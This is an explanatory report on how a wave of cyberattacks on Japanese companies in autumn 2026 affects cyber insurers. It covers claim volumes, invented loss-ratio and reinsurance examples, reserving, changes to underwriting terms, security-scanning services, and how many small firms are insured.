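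The breach could also lead to six notifications to insurers, if Scala and all five clients had cyber policies. The clients would claim under first-party cover, mainly for the cost of notices and call centres. Scala would claim for its own investigation and repairs, and under third-party cover for any compensation it owed the clients. The number of these companies that notified an insurer is not public. Sompo Japan sells cyber insurance itself and may have paid its own costs.

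The same loss could appear in more than one of the six notifications. Suppose Daiwa spends ¥20 million on contacting customers and its insurer reimburses it. The insurer then recovers the money from Scala, whose own insurer pays. Two insurers have each opened a file and paid ¥20 million, but the total loss is still ¥20 million, borne by Scala's insurer. If Scala's contract with Daiwa caps its liability at, say, ¥5 million, Daiwa's insurer bears the other ¥15 million.

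Scala had only a few affected clients, but the breach at Arara Message exposed data held for as many as 380 companies, Jiji Press reported.

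## What the extra claims may cost the insurers

The Arara Message breach alone could have led to as many as 380 notifications, but most of the clients that made announcements had lost little more than email addresses. A threefold rise in notifications could therefore lead to a smaller rise in payouts. Payouts could also more than triple if the extra claims include several very expensive ones.

Some claims close without a payout, but Japanese insurers do not seem to have published the share that do. The US cyber insurer Coalition (2026) resolved 64% of closed claims with no out-of-pocket loss for the policyholder. That is not necessarily the share closed without a payout, because it could include claims that Coalition paid in full.

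Claims that do lead to a payout vary widely in cost. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) cites figures from the broker Willis showing that direct attacks on policyholders made up 58% of ransomware notifications and 95% of the costs. Attacks on their suppliers made up the rest, so the average direct attack cost about 14 times as much as the average supplier incident.

In Japan, supplier breaches accounted for 69% of the leaks that listed companies disclosed in the three weeks from 19 October. If they made up the same share of the extra insurance claims, and relative costs matched those in Willis's data, the average extra claim would cost about 60% as much as Willis's average claim. That figure is probably too low for Japan. Ransomware is unusually expensive for the direct victim, whose systems stop working and whose insurer, outside Japan, may reimburse a ransom. But for data breaches,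 Willis found that third parties were responsible for nearly half of the losses.

The number of claims and their total cost can move in opposite directions. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) covers US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Between 2024 and 2025, their claims fell from about 15 to 10 per 100 policies, while the average cost per claim rose from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million. The total cost per 100 policies therefore rose by about a third, from $33 million to $44 million.

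Policy limits cap what insurers pay for the largest breaches. If Park24 had a policy with a ¥1 billion limit, its insurer would pay at most 18% of the ¥5.5 billion loss from the Times Car breach. GMO Internet Group promised every customer of its foreign exchange trading service ¥5,000 after an attack, as well as compensation for losses, according to The Indian Express' *Japanese companies compensate users as cyberattacks buffet economy*. GMO could not yet estimate the total, but if it had a policy with a limit, its insurer would know from the first day the most it could owe.

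A shortage of investigators could make ordinary claims more expensive. The head of the Israeli security company Sygnia said the company had turned away about as many victims in a single day as from January to June, according to UA.News' *Кіберкомпанії повідомили про сплеск інцидентів у жовтні 2026 року*. Investigators in such demand can charge more, and an online shop that has to wait for them may stay closed longer and claim more for lost profit.

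### A model of the loss ratio

An invented insurer shows how much depends on the length of the surge and the cost of the extra claims. It earns ¥12 billion a year in cyber premiums, about a quarter of the Japanese market, and normally receives 100 claims a month at an average cost of ¥5 million. Its loss ratio is:

(normal claims × normal cost + extra claims × cost of each extra claim) ÷ premiums

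In a normal year, 1,200 claims cost ¥6 billion, or 50% of premiums. When claims triple, the insurer receives 200 extra claims a month.

| Invented case | Extra claims in the year | Cost of all claims | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 0 | ¥6 billion | 50% |
| Claims triple in October only | 200 | ¥7 billion | 58% |
| Claims triple from October to March | 1,200 | ¥12 billion | 100% |
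| The same, but each extra claim costs half as much | 1,200 | ¥9 billion | 75% |

If extra claims cost 60% as much as normal ones, as in the calculation from Willis's figures, six months of tripled claims would produce a loss ratio of 80%.

If staff, commissions and other expenses take 35% of premiums, the insurer breaks even at a loss ratio of 65%, which leaves ¥1.8 billion for extra claims. At ¥5 million each, that would cover 360 claims, less than two months of the surge. To break even after six months, the insurer could pay no more than ¥1.5 million per extra claim on average.

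The surge already looks unlikely to be confined to October, because MM Research Institute counted 23% more leaks in November. If claims tripled for six months and each cost the normal amount, the year's claims bill would double. The three major insurers' cyber premiums grew by 11.5% in the half-year to September, which would not make up for that increase.

The insurer's normal loss ratio matters just as much. An insurer that starts at 25% would reach only 50% after the same six months and still make a comfortable profit. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) gives 2025 loss ratios for large US cyber insurers that range from under 4% at Starr to 88% at Berkshire Hathaway, with Beazley at 16%. The model's starting ratio of 50% is close to the US average, but a Japanese insurer's figure could be very different.

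### What Tokio Marine expects

Yoshinari Endo of Tokio Marine said on 19 November that the company expected some effect on its full-year results. It also expected its cyber insurance business to remain profitable in fiscal 2026 and losses to stay within the assumptions of its initial annual plan, The Straits Times reported. Sompo and MS&AD do not appear to have given a comparable forecast.

It is unclear whether Endo meant the plan for cyber insurance or for the whole group. A group plan has to allow for earthquakes and typhoons, so it could absorb a large rise in cyber claims. Keeping the cyber business itself profitable is harder. The invented insurer's cyber business would lose money if claims tripled for six months, even if each extra claim cost half the usual amount. Tokio Marine must therefore expect a milder surge or be better able to absorb the losses. It may expect the surge to be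 short or the claims to be small, it may normally have a low loss ratio, or it may have passed much of the risk to reinsurers. When Endo spoke, the company had seen October's notifications but could have known the final cost of very few of them.

The groups' overall profits are much less exposed. dpa-AFX's *Tokio Marine Holdings, Inc. Full Year Income Drops* (2026) reports group revenue of ¥8.87 trillion and profit of ¥980 billion for the year to March 2026. Tokio Marine does not seem to publish cyber premiums as a share of its revenue, but the roughly ¥50 billion of cyber premiums for all of Japan would be less than 0.6% of that revenue.

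If the loss ratio across Japan's cyber insurance market rose by 50 percentage points, as in the model's worst case, the extra cost would be about ¥25 billion. That is about 2.5% of Tokio Marine's annual profit, and the company would bear only part of the cost. This calculation leaves out cyber policies that the group sells overseas.

### Setting money aside

Insurers recognise the cost of a claim well before they pay it. When a policyholder reports a loss, the insurer estimates the claim's eventual cost and sets that amount aside as a case reserve, then revises the estimate as investigators report and invoices come in. It also sets money aside for losses that have happened but that policyholders have not yet reported, known as incurred but not reported (IBNR) claims.

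Suppose an insurer has paid ¥0.2 billion by the end of December on incidents from the previous three months, and holds ¥0.9 billion in case reserves for them and ¥0.4 billion for IBNR claims. The three months have then cost it ¥1.5 billion, and this total, not just the ¥0.2 billion paid, goes into the loss ratio. If the claims eventually cost ¥1.8 billion, the ¥0.3 billion shortfall, which insurers call adverse development, reduces its profit in a later period.

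IBNR claims are especially hard to estimate during a surge. An insurer that usually receives 80% of a month's claims by the end of that month would expect 375 in total for October if it had received 300 by October 31. But if warnings from the authorities led customers to search their logs and report sooner than usual, the true total could be nearer 300. If many intruders remain undetected, it could be well above 375. Currat and colleagues say that companies sometimes detect and report incidents months after the first intrusion, which distorts insurers' estimates of both the timing and the cost of losses.

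Policy terms also affect which period a loss counts in. If the policy uses the date of discovery, an August intrusion found in October counts as an October loss. If it uses the date of the intrusion, it counts as an August loss, and the insurer should have allowed for it in its September accounts, before anyone had found the intrusion.

Liability claims are the slowest to settle. *Best's Market Segment Report*, from the rating agency AM Best, found that US surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that standard insurers avoid, had paid out a smaller share of their premiums than standard insurers but had a higher loss ratio once reserves were included, at 55.9% against 50.2%. AM Best thinks they may be insuring business whose losses take longer to settle. Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reported signs that claims in the US market may eventually cost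 more than insurers first estimated. In Japan, Times Car customers were still preparing to sue in the autumn, and compensation will also be among the last costs that insurers know.

#### Whether January is realistic

The unnamed insurance executive in Báo Mới predicted that losses from October onwards would not be known until January 2027 at the earliest. This prediction does not seem to have appeared elsewhere.

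The timing is plausible for a first estimate. A company that discovered a break-in on 31 October has until 30 December to send the PPC its final report, which must give the cause. The insurer should then know roughly how many people the company had to contact and what the investigation cost. It also needs an estimate in January to close its accounts for October to December, which Japanese insurers usually publish in February. The final cost will take longer to establish, particularly for breaches discovered in November and for any that lead to lawsuits.

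### What reinsurers would pay

Reinsurers will bear part of the cost, but how much depends on the type of contract. Under a quota share contract, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of every premium and pays the same percentage of every claim. If the invented insurer reinsured half of its business this way, its worst-case claims would fall from ¥12 billion to ¥6 billion, but it would also give up half of its premiums. Its loss ratio would therefore still be 100%, before any commission from the reinsurer.

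Under an excess-of-loss contract, a reinsurer pays the part of a single event's cost that exceeds an agreed amount. Suppose the insurer bears the first ¥1 billion of each event. If 400 of its customers each claim ¥5 million after a breach at the same supplier, the event costs ¥2 billion and the reinsurer pays half. But if the 1,200 extra claims each come from a separate break-in, no event comes close to ¥1 billion and the reinsurer pays nothing. An insurer can instead buy a contract that covers its total losses for the year, but this is harder to get at a reasonable price when claims are already rising.

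The definition of an event could therefore be worth a lot of money. The losses of Arara Message's clients came from one breach at one supplier, so they would probably count as one event. It would be harder to argue that the attacks GMO Cybersecurity attributes to a single group using Artex were one event, because the intruders broke into each company's systems separately.

Insurers can also pass risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers placed more than $1.3 billion of cyber catastrophe bonds in 2025, according to Hinton. These bonds are meant for rare, very large events, so a few months of higher claims probably wouldn't trigger a payout.

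### Why insurers fear accumulation more

An insurer can plan for many separate breaches. If it normally receives 100 unrelated claims a month, the number will fall between about 90 and 110 in roughly two months out of three. A jump to 300 is far too large to be chance, so either the risk has risen or many of the claims are linked (accumulation). If the risk has risen, the insurer will lose money on policies it has already sold, but it can charge more when customers renew. With accumulation, the whole loss can arrive before the insurer has time to change anything.

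If 400 of the invented insurer's customers use the same email service and an intruder steals their mailing lists, claims of ¥600,000 each would total ¥240 million and add two percentage points to the loss ratio. If the 400 instead share a cloud provider, and an attack on it stops them trading for a week, claims of ¥20 million each would total ¥8 billion and add 67 points. Many of Japan's supplier breaches that autumn were like the first case, but the ransomware attack on IDC Frontier was closer to the second.

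Policy limits help less here than with a single large breach, because every claim can be well below its limit. Limits of ¥100 million on 400 policies would still leave the insurer exposed to ¥40 billion, more than three times its annual premiums. Insurers also use exclusions, limits on particular types of loss, and caps on the total cover they sell. Currat and colleagues call such controls imperfect, partly because insurers often do not know which suppliers their customers depend on.

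Cyberattacks can also lead to claims on other types of insurance. In the NotPetya attack of 2017, in which destructive software spread between companies around the world, about 85% of insured losses were claimed on property policies that did not mention cyberattacks. An insurer that counted only its cyber policies would have missed most of that exposure.

Insurers have had few large accumulation losses to learn from, so they rely on computer simulations, mostly from three specialist companies. These simulations can give different results for the same set of policies. Currat and colleagues also describe a simpler method: taking a real event and asking how much worse it could have been. The PHP flaws would suit this method well. If criminals had found them before the researchers did, they could have attacked a large share of the world's websites before any fix existed.

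#### The Microsoft outage

Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of email and office software, failed for about 38 hours from 12 November, including some 18 hours of severe disruption. The cause was a network upgrade rather than an attack. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) gives estimates of the insured losses worldwide. The risk analytics company CyberCube thought they would probably be under $100 million, the rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated $300 million to $500 million, and the broker Acrisure estimated $700 million.

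All of these are small for a failure that affected users in more than 70 countries. Báo Mới's *Sự cố Microsoft 365* reported that CyberCube expected the failure to add no more than two percentage points to the global cyber loss ratio. Many policies do not cover accidental failures at a supplier, and those that do usually have a waiting period. Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones por la caída* (2026) reported that the reinsurance broker Marsh Re put this period at four hours for small companies and 12 or more for large ones. A company also has to prove that it lost income or had extra costs, and an office that sent its invoices a day late may have lost nothing.

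The outage shows that an event can affect a huge number of policyholders and still cost insurers fairly little. It is weaker evidence about the cost of a malicious attack, which more policies would cover and which could destroy data as well as interrupt a service. Customers also found other ways to communicate while Microsoft's email was down, but a retailer that lost its online shop would find it much harder to replace.

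### Claims in other countries

American insurers reported 56,323 claims in 2025, 20% more than in 2024, but the number of policies rose by 33%, so claims per policy fell by about 10%. In Japan, by contrast, growth in the number of policies explains very little of October's surge. Most of the new American policies were small additions to other business insurance, which probably lowered the average number of claims per policy. The two countries' figures are at least similar in kind, because US insurers also count claims when policyholders report them, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators.

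The US loss ratio still rose, from 48.7% to 53%, as prices fell and large companies' claims became more expensive. Chubb found that the average cost of a claim at smaller companies fell from about $215,000 to $142,000. Even the lower figure is about ¥22 million, more than four times the ¥5 million in the model. But Chubb's smaller companies can have revenue of up to $99 million, and lawsuits are more common in the United States. Chubb says the lack of such lawsuits is a main reason costs are lower in Europe, and Japanese claims may be cheaper for the same reason.

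More recent figures suggest that the autumn surge extended beyond Japan. According to CNA, Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May. That is about 2.2 times as many, not far below Sompo's increase, but the comparison covers only two fortnights and counts incidents that may never become claims.

The 16 companies in the Reuters survey gave more mixed answers about how serious the incidents were. The American security company Rapid7 had 41% more incidents than a year earlier, but no increase in severe ones. Sophos, a British security company, had no increase in incidents, yet its paid hours of work rose by 23%, UA.News reported. An insurer whose claims followed Rapid7's pattern would handle many more claims but perhaps pay out only slightly more. If they followed Sophos's pattern, its costs would rise, and it could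 not see this from the number of claims.

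## How insurers are changing their terms and checking customers' systems

Cyber policies in Japan usually last a year, so insurers can't change a customer's terms in response to October's claims until the policy comes up for renewal. A company that renewed on 1 September 2026 keeps its price and limit until September 2027. Stricter terms will therefore do little to improve insurers' results in fiscal 2026, but they could affect what cover companies can get in 2027.

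### How an insurer judges a customer

Insurers usually start with a questionnaire about the applicant's systems and safeguards. Currat and colleagues report that insurers combine business customers' answers with outside information, such as a security rating from a specialist company, and may look more closely at riskier applicants. Common requirements include multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), software that monitors computers for signs of an intruder, and reliable backups. Insurers also increasingly want a list of the applicant's suppliers and evidence that the applicant checks the important ones.

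If the answers are poor, the insurer can charge more, raise the excess, lower the limit, set a smaller limit for one kind of loss (a sub-limit), or refuse cover. Allianz turned down a financial company because it had not adequately protected its network and computers, according to Pain and Romanosky's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2026), a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance company chief executives. Allianz also refused an airport that had weak backups and no multifactor authentication for remote logins.

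In Japan, the questionnaire already had a large effect on price before the surge. A Sompo Japan brochure for commerce association members advertises a discount that can reach 60% or more for companies that submit a security check sheet. Mitsui Sumitomo, part of MS&AD, offered up to 60% on the same basis in its scheme for chambers of commerce, plus a 20% group discount. A company that received both discounts in full paid 32% of the standard premium (0.8 × 0.4).

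Mitsui Sumitomo's seminar slides from March 2026 give sample premiums for a haulier, a food manufacturer and a supermarket, each with revenue of ¥1 billion, limits of ¥100 million and a 60% discount. The premiums range from about ¥100,000 to ¥310,000 a year without cover for lost profit, and from about ¥480,000 to ¥640,000 with it. If the discount applies to the whole premium, these companies would pay two and a half times as much without it, so good answers save them between about ¥150,000 and ¥960,000 a year.

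The customer fills in the check sheet itself, and may not know that an old server is still running. Some of the usual questions are also less useful against data theft than against ransomware. Backups, for example, let a company restore its database but don't stop an intruder from keeping a stolen copy. The insurance broker Lockton says that underwriters, who decide whether and on what terms to insure a customer, are paying more attention to exposures and less to ticking off safeguards. For a Japanese retailer, that could mean asking how many customer records it holds and when it deletes them, which would have mattered at Times Car.

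### Tokio Marine's options

The Straits Times reported that Yoshinari Endo said Tokio Marine may cap payouts or tighten terms depending on a customer's risk. The company does not appear to have published a start date or the standard customers would have to meet. None of the three major groups appears to have announced a rise in cyber premiums.

Competition may be one reason insurers are changing their terms and checking customers' systems rather than only raising prices. Currat and colleagues describe falling premium rates worldwide, while S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes a sustained increase in claims pressure. An insurer that only raised prices could lose careful customers, whom its rivals most want. An insurer could also charge many customers more without announcing an increase by making the check sheet harder to pass.

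The choice of terms matters a lot, as the earlier example of a retailer that lost 100,000 records shows. Its breach cost ¥94.4 million, including ¥50 million of vouchers and ¥3 million of improvements that the policy did not cover. The table compares this with a small breach with ¥5 million of covered costs and no vouchers.

| Terms | Insurer pays on the retailer's breach | Insurer pays on the small breach |
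|---|---|---|
| Original: limit ¥100 million, excess ¥1 million | ¥90.4 million | ¥4 million |
| Limit cut to ¥50 million | ¥50.0 million | ¥4 million |
| Excess raised to ¥10 million | ¥81.4 million | Nothing |
| Sub-limit of ¥10 million for vouchers | ¥50.4 million | ¥4 million |

A lower limit saves an insurer a lot of money, but only on large breaches, so it would suit an insurer that feared another breach like the one at Times Car. The surge so far is in the number of claims, however, and if most of the extra claims are small, a higher excess would save more. A higher excess would also leave small companies to pay for investigators themselves, and some might decide not to hire any.

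### SOMPO Cyber Risk Scan and similar services

Sompo is also trying to prevent claims. At the end of October it announced SOMPO Cyber Risk Scan, due to start on 1 December (クラウド Watch, *損保ジャパン・SOMPOリスク・TrendAIが連携、損保ジャパンのサイバー保険契約者にASMを提供*, 2026). Sompo Japan runs it with a sister company, SOMPO Risk Management, and TrendAI, Trend Micro's brand for business customers.

The service uses attack surface management (ASM), which continuously scans a company's internet-facing systems without needing access to its internal network. The software looks for websites, servers and login pages, including any the company has forgotten, and checks them for known flaws and unsafe settings.

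According to FinWave Japan, Sompo Japan scans only companies that have agreed to it. Its cyber policyholders get an account for an online dashboard with their latest scan results and suggested fixes. A support desk answers questions about the dashboard and the findings. Companies without a policy can have one simplified scan before they decide whether to buy.

The single scan could also help Sompo, because it can reveal weaknesses that the applicant left off its check sheet. Sompo does not appear to have said whether scan results will affect premiums, limits or renewals. Some customers may refuse the scan until it does. Pain and Romanosky note that policyholders may worry that sharing security information will lead to worse terms. Others may never hear of the service. In a survey by the insurer QBE, nearly a third of respondents did not know of any free risk management services in their cyber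 policy.

When the three companies announced the service, they cited the 226 ransomware cases reported to Japanese police in 2025. They had probably been planning the service before October's claims.

MS&AD already had a similar product, MS&AD Cyber Risk Finder, which Mitsui Sumitomo was promoting in March. Customers can use it to examine their business partners as well as themselves. This could be valuable after an autumn in which so many leaks came from suppliers, since a retailer could check an email provider before sharing its mailing list. Tokio Marine's free hotline is for customers who already suspect an attack.

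### What an outside scan would have found

Nobody seems to have published a test of these services against the autumn attacks, but the way the attacks worked gives a fair idea of what a scan would catch.

| Weakness | Where it appeared | Would an outside scan find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Old software with a published flaw | JPCERT/CC's Case A | Usually, if the version is visible from outside |
| Configuration files or backups left open | Case A | Often |
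| Metabase on a company's own server | Case C | It could find the server at any time, but recognise the flaw only after its disclosure |
| API that fails to check permissions | A2B attacks | Rarely |
| Malicious program on an inner server | Case D, Ymirlink | Rarely |
| Stolen administrator login | Rakuten Drive | No, though a separate search for leaked passwords might |

Scans would be most useful for catching the basic lapses that the National Cybersecurity Office found in several breaches. They can also help when a serious flaw appears in widely used software. An insurer that knew which customers ran a vulnerable version of PHP could have warned them on 21 October. In March 2024, insurers told policyholders about a flaw in Citrix software and how to fix it, according to Pain and Romanosky. The customer still has to install the update, and a small company may have nobody to do it.

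The API is harder to check with an outside scan. In the earlier order-lookup example, the shop's server may be fully up to date, and a scanner cannot detect that order 1048 belongs to somebody else. A tester could find the fault by opening two accounts, placing an order with one and then requesting it with the other. Pain and Romanosky say that outside scans give only a partial picture, and that insurers need to combine them with information about a company's internal systems.

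A penetration tester could find the fault, but Currat and colleagues cite a price of $20,000 to $120,000 per test. Even the lower figure, about ¥3.2 million, is 22 times the average Japanese cyber premium, so an insurer could not include a test in an ordinary small policy. It is also more than three times the largest saving in Mitsui Sumitomo's examples, so the discount would not pay for one.

The Swiss insurer Helvetia refers customers to a cheaper, two-day check in which security specialists try to break in using only public information. They might find a faulty API by examining a published app, though two days is not long. The customer pays a fixed fee and may get better insurance terms if it acts on the advice.

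AI may lower the price of security testing much further, and Currat and colleagues cite a prediction that automated penetration tests will cost almost nothing. Artex, the tool attackers used against Japanese companies, was made for authorised testing, so insurers could use similar software to look for the same faults before attackers do. They would need broader consent than for an outside scan, because a test that logs in and changes orders could disrupt a working shop.

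### Whether insurance makes companies more secure

Most of the favourable evidence that Pain and Romanosky cite comes from surveys by companies with a commercial interest. Delinea, a security company, found that about 96% of the companies it surveyed had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, 76% had invested more in security to apply for cover. These figures suggest that insurers' requirements influence spending, but they don't show that the companies then had fewer breaches.

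Another study in the report found that organisations that regularly test their incident response plans are significantly less likely to make breach-related claims. Claims are closer to the right measure, but these organisations are probably careful in other ways too, which may explain some of the difference.

The most useful evidence in the report is a study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen. Ning used data from one of the largest insurance brokers on cyber policies sold in the United States from 2019 to 2022, along with incident records and outside security ratings. For 2021 and 2022, the data also included companies' own assessments of their security.

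Applicants' self-assessments predicted whether they obtained cover, but the outside ratings did not, although such ratings have been shown to help predict incidents. The ratings also had no meaningful effect on small firms' premiums. This may be partly because often only large insurers have access to them. Insurers seemed to control their risk mainly by capping cover, especially for large companies, and Tokio Marine's suggestion that it may cap payouts is consistent with this. Sompo's scans could give it the kind of information that the insurers in Ning's data appeared to neglect.

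Ning found no evidence, in either companies' ratings or their incidents, that they became careless once insured. This answers a common objection to cyber insurance, known as moral hazard, but it does not show that insurance improves security, because the finding would be the same if insurance had no effect. The data also end four years before the attacks on Japanese companies.

Currat and colleagues argue that insurers can raise standards by making cover or discounts depend on certain safeguards. They also warn that some companies may rely on insurance instead of improving their security. Their evidence of a benefit comes from studies cited by the Geneva Association, so the two reports do not independently support the same conclusion.

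Sompo could get better evidence of how much the scans help by sending reminders about the service to a randomly chosen half of its policyholders and later comparing the two halves' claims. Comparing customers who accept the scan with those who refuse would be misleading, because the volunteers are probably more careful.

### The case for and against tighter terms

If insurers offer every company the same terms, careful companies pay for the losses of careless ones, and an insurer that keeps losing money may stop selling cyber cover. Currat and colleagues report that when ransomware losses rose sharply in the past, many insurers raised premiums, set sub-limits for ransomware and demanded stronger safeguards. Premium rates rose in 2021 and 2022 and have since fallen, so a hard market need not last.

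But a discount or a threat of refusal improves security only if the insurer requires the right safeguards. Multifactor authentication and good backups would not have stopped the attacker in the order-lookup example. A shop could meet every requirement on a typical list, earn the full discount and still expose its customers' addresses. Currat and colleagues also warn that when many insurers rely on the same standards, risk can become concentrated across the market.

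If a company checks its suppliers poorly, some insurers raise its excess or exclude breaches at an important supplier from its cover. This gives companies a reason to choose suppliers carefully, but it may be unfair. Ymirlink's clients could hardly have found the flaw in its program, and an exclusion would have left them to pay for notices and call centres themselves.

Refusing cover can do more harm, because the company then goes without the insurer's payments, investigators and lawyers. Insurance pays close to 70% of the cost of an incident for small and medium-sized policyholders in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to Pain and Romanosky's report. Small firms already find cyber insurance hard to buy, and long technical questionnaires discourage some from applying. Those with the weakest systems may also be the least able to pay for the improvements an insurer demands.

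An insurer could instead make its terms depend on repairs. If a scan found an unpatched server, the insurer could offer a limit of ¥50 million and raise it to ¥100 million once the customer had installed the update. Pain and Romanosky report that some insurers already reduce the excess for customers who use their security services. Sompo's dashboard could let an insurer verify such a repair remotely, but not the repair of a faulty API that the scan had missed.

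## Which companies have cyber insurance and which do not

Japan's cyber insurance market has grown quickly from a small base. GIAJ counted about 26,000 contracts in fiscal 2016 and about 345,000 in fiscal 2025, according to IT之家, an average increase of about 33% a year. Total premiums grew more slowly, reaching ¥50 billion in fiscal 2025. Báo Mới reports that this was nearly five times the 2016 total, which implies a little over ¥10 billion in 2016. The average premium per contract therefore fell from about ¥400,000 to ¥145,000. Such a large fall suggests that most of the new customers were smaller companies or bought narrower cover, though insurers may also have cut their prices.

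The pattern was different from April to September 2026. The three major insurers had 5.4% more contracts and 11.5% more in premiums than a year earlier, so the average premium per contract rose by about 6%. GIAJ told the FSA in December 2025 that corporate insurance rates were rising generally, but it did not single out cyber cover. Cyber insurance prices have been falling worldwide, so higher coverage limits or larger customers may explain more of the increase than higher prices.

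The number of contracts is only a rough guide to the number of insured companies. For example, a parent company can use one policy to cover all the group companies that share its computer system, according to Sompo Japan's brochure for commerce associations.

### The GIAJ survey and large companies

The 8.8% figure for small and medium-sized companies comes from an online survey that GIAJ ran from 29 August to 1 September 2025, more than a year before the surge in claims. The 1,050 respondents were managers and employees involved in their company's insurance. Take-up was 4.1% in fiscal 2021, when GIAJ began the survey. Horiguchi reports that about half of the 2025 respondents did not know cyber insurance existed.

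| Companies | Share with cyber insurance | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized, 2021 | 4.1% | GIAJ, 1,031 respondents |
| Small and medium-sized, 2023 | About 5% | GIAJ's chairman |
| Small and medium-sized, 2025 | 8.8% | GIAJ, 1,050 respondents |
| Large | Nearly half | Báo Mới, survey not named |
| 1,000 or more employees, 2025 | 58.6% | Assured, 500 respondents |

The increase among small companies since 2021 is probably real, because with samples of about 1,000, chance would rarely move the results by more than two percentage points. Most of the increase seems to be recent, since GIAJ's chairman still put take-up at about 5% in June 2024.

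Question wording may have affected the 2025 figure of 8.8% more than chance did. In GIAJ's *中小企業におけるリスク意識・対策実態調査2024* (2025), the full results of the previous year's survey, 14.5% of respondents named cyber insurance among their measures against cyber risk. Two fifths of insured companies are unlikely to have cancelled their policies within a year, and the 8.8% may come from a separate question about which policies a company holds. The 2024 respondents were also more likely to see cyber risk as a threat to their business, with 43.2% naming it, compared with 32.7% in 2025.

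In the 2024 survey, 43.5% of respondents worked at firms with five people or fewer. If the 2025 sample was similar, the 8.8% figure combines very small businesses, such as corner shops and family workshops, with manufacturers that have 200 employees and may be much more likely to have cover.

The figure for companies with at least 1,000 employees comes from a survey by Assured, a Japanese company that rates businesses' security, reported in @IT's *「何円損したか不明」がサイバー攻撃経験企業の3割、「委託先が原因」が5割 対策強化の障壁は？* (2026). Assured asked people in IT and security departments, who may not always know what insurance their employer has. Two thirds of them said their company had suffered a direct attack or security incident, which may have prompted some companies to buy cover. Both figures for large companies suggest they are about six times as likely as small ones to be insured.

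### Why small companies go without

Many owners have never considered cyber insurance. In the 2024 survey, 43% did not know of it and only 12.5% knew the details. But lack of awareness only partly explains why so few have it. If half of the 2025 respondents knew of it and 8.8% had it, more than four fifths of those who knew of it had not bought it.

Price is one obstacle to buying insurance. For a company with sales of ¥1 billion, the reported premium of several hundred thousand yen a year is less than 0.1% of sales, but at a 2% profit margin, a ¥500,000 premium would take 2.5% of its profit. The 2024 survey asked companies that recognised cyber risk why they had done nothing about it. The most common reason, given by 24.1%, was that they could not spare the money. Another 17.9% thought an incident unlikely, and 16.9% did not know what one might cost them. These answers explain why companies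 took no precautions at all, so they are only indirect evidence of why companies don't buy insurance.

Going without cyber insurance can be a reasonable choice. Among the 45 companies in the 2024 survey harmed by a cyber incident, the median loss was ¥1.75 million, or about twelve years of average premiums, and none reported losing ¥50 million or more. A policy is more valuable against a rare, expensive breach. Sompo Japan's brochure gives the example of a small retailer that loses 1,000 customers' card details and faces costs of about ¥26 million, which could put it out of business.

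Owners may underestimate the chance of such a loss. Daisuke Kyogaku of Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire said many small companies do not expect to be attacked because they think their information is unimportant. In a May 2025 survey by the research company Teikoku Databank, 28.1% of small businesses said they had experienced a cyberattack, according to Nippon.com's *Survey Finds a Third of Japanese Firms Have Experienced a Cyberattack*. In the month before the survey, 7.9% had experienced one, compared with 6.7% of companies of all sizes. Many of these attacks may have done no damage, but they show that attackers do not ignore small companies. In GIAJ's 2024 survey, 64.4% of the companies harmed by a cyber incident had thought it would never happen to them, compared with 39.9% of companies harmed by any kind of risk.

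Small companies are also more likely to lack someone to handle information security. The Bugin Regional Economic Research Institute surveyed companies in Saitama, north of Tokyo, in 2025. Among those with fewer than 100 employees, 21.4% had nobody in charge of information security or did not know who was, compared with 2.8% of larger companies.

This makes it harder to apply for insurance. Insurers are reluctant to cover companies that cannot describe their cyber risks and safeguards, Báo Mới reports. Sompo Japan warns in its brochure that it may cancel the policy or refuse to pay if an applicant gives a wrong answer on an important point, deliberately or through gross negligence. An owner who ticks a box without knowing whether the company's server is up to date could pay premiums for years and then have a claim rejected.

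### Demand since October

Contracts and premiums grew from April to September, before October's attacks, so that growth is not evidence of how companies responded to them. The best evidence of their response is the tripling of enquiries at Sompo, but the figure in The Straits Times is for requests to raise or widen cover, which would mostly come from companies that already have a policy. If most of the new demand comes from existing customers, premiums could rise quickly while the share of companies with insurance hardly changes.

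The callers who asked Sompo Japan how soon a policy could start were probably new customers. The wait depends on the scheme. Policies under Sompo Japan's scheme for commerce associations start on the first of the month, and companies must apply by the 15th of the month before. A shop that applied on 20 October would have had no cover until 1 December. Mitsui Sumitomo's scheme for chambers of commerce accepted applications until the end of the preceding month under its 2025 rules, so the same shop could have been insured from 1 November.

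Báo Mới reports a prediction that the number of companies buying cover will rise sharply after October. No insurer appears to have published sales figures for October or November.

### Adverse selection

Insurers may worry about adverse selection. If companies know more about their own risk than insurers do, those most likely to suffer an attack have the strongest reason to buy cover.

Suppose 100 companies buy policies at the same price. Ninety are careful and average ¥100,000 a year each in claims, while ten are careless and average ¥1 million each. The insurer must charge each company ¥190,000 a year to cover claims alone. If half of the careful companies find this too expensive and leave, the required premium rises to about ¥264,000, which gives the remaining careful companies more reason to leave.

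The rise in enquiries does not show that this is happening in Japan. News of the breaches could have frightened careful and careless companies equally, in which case insurers would gain customers without the average risk getting worse. Some companies may also buy for reasons unrelated to their own risk. In GIAJ's first survey, in 2021, some policyholders said they had bought cyber cover because of an arrangement with their parent company.

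The obstacles facing small companies may even leave riskier companies uninsured, because those with no security staff and badly kept systems often do not know about cyber insurance or cannot complete the forms. This fits Ning's US data, in which companies with better self-assessments were more likely to obtain cover. Insurers can also reduce adverse selection by offering discounts for good safeguards or requiring buyers to meet security standards (Geneva Association, 2026). But a company that noticed strange traffic on its server in October may still have good reason to buy a policy quickly without disclosing what it saw.

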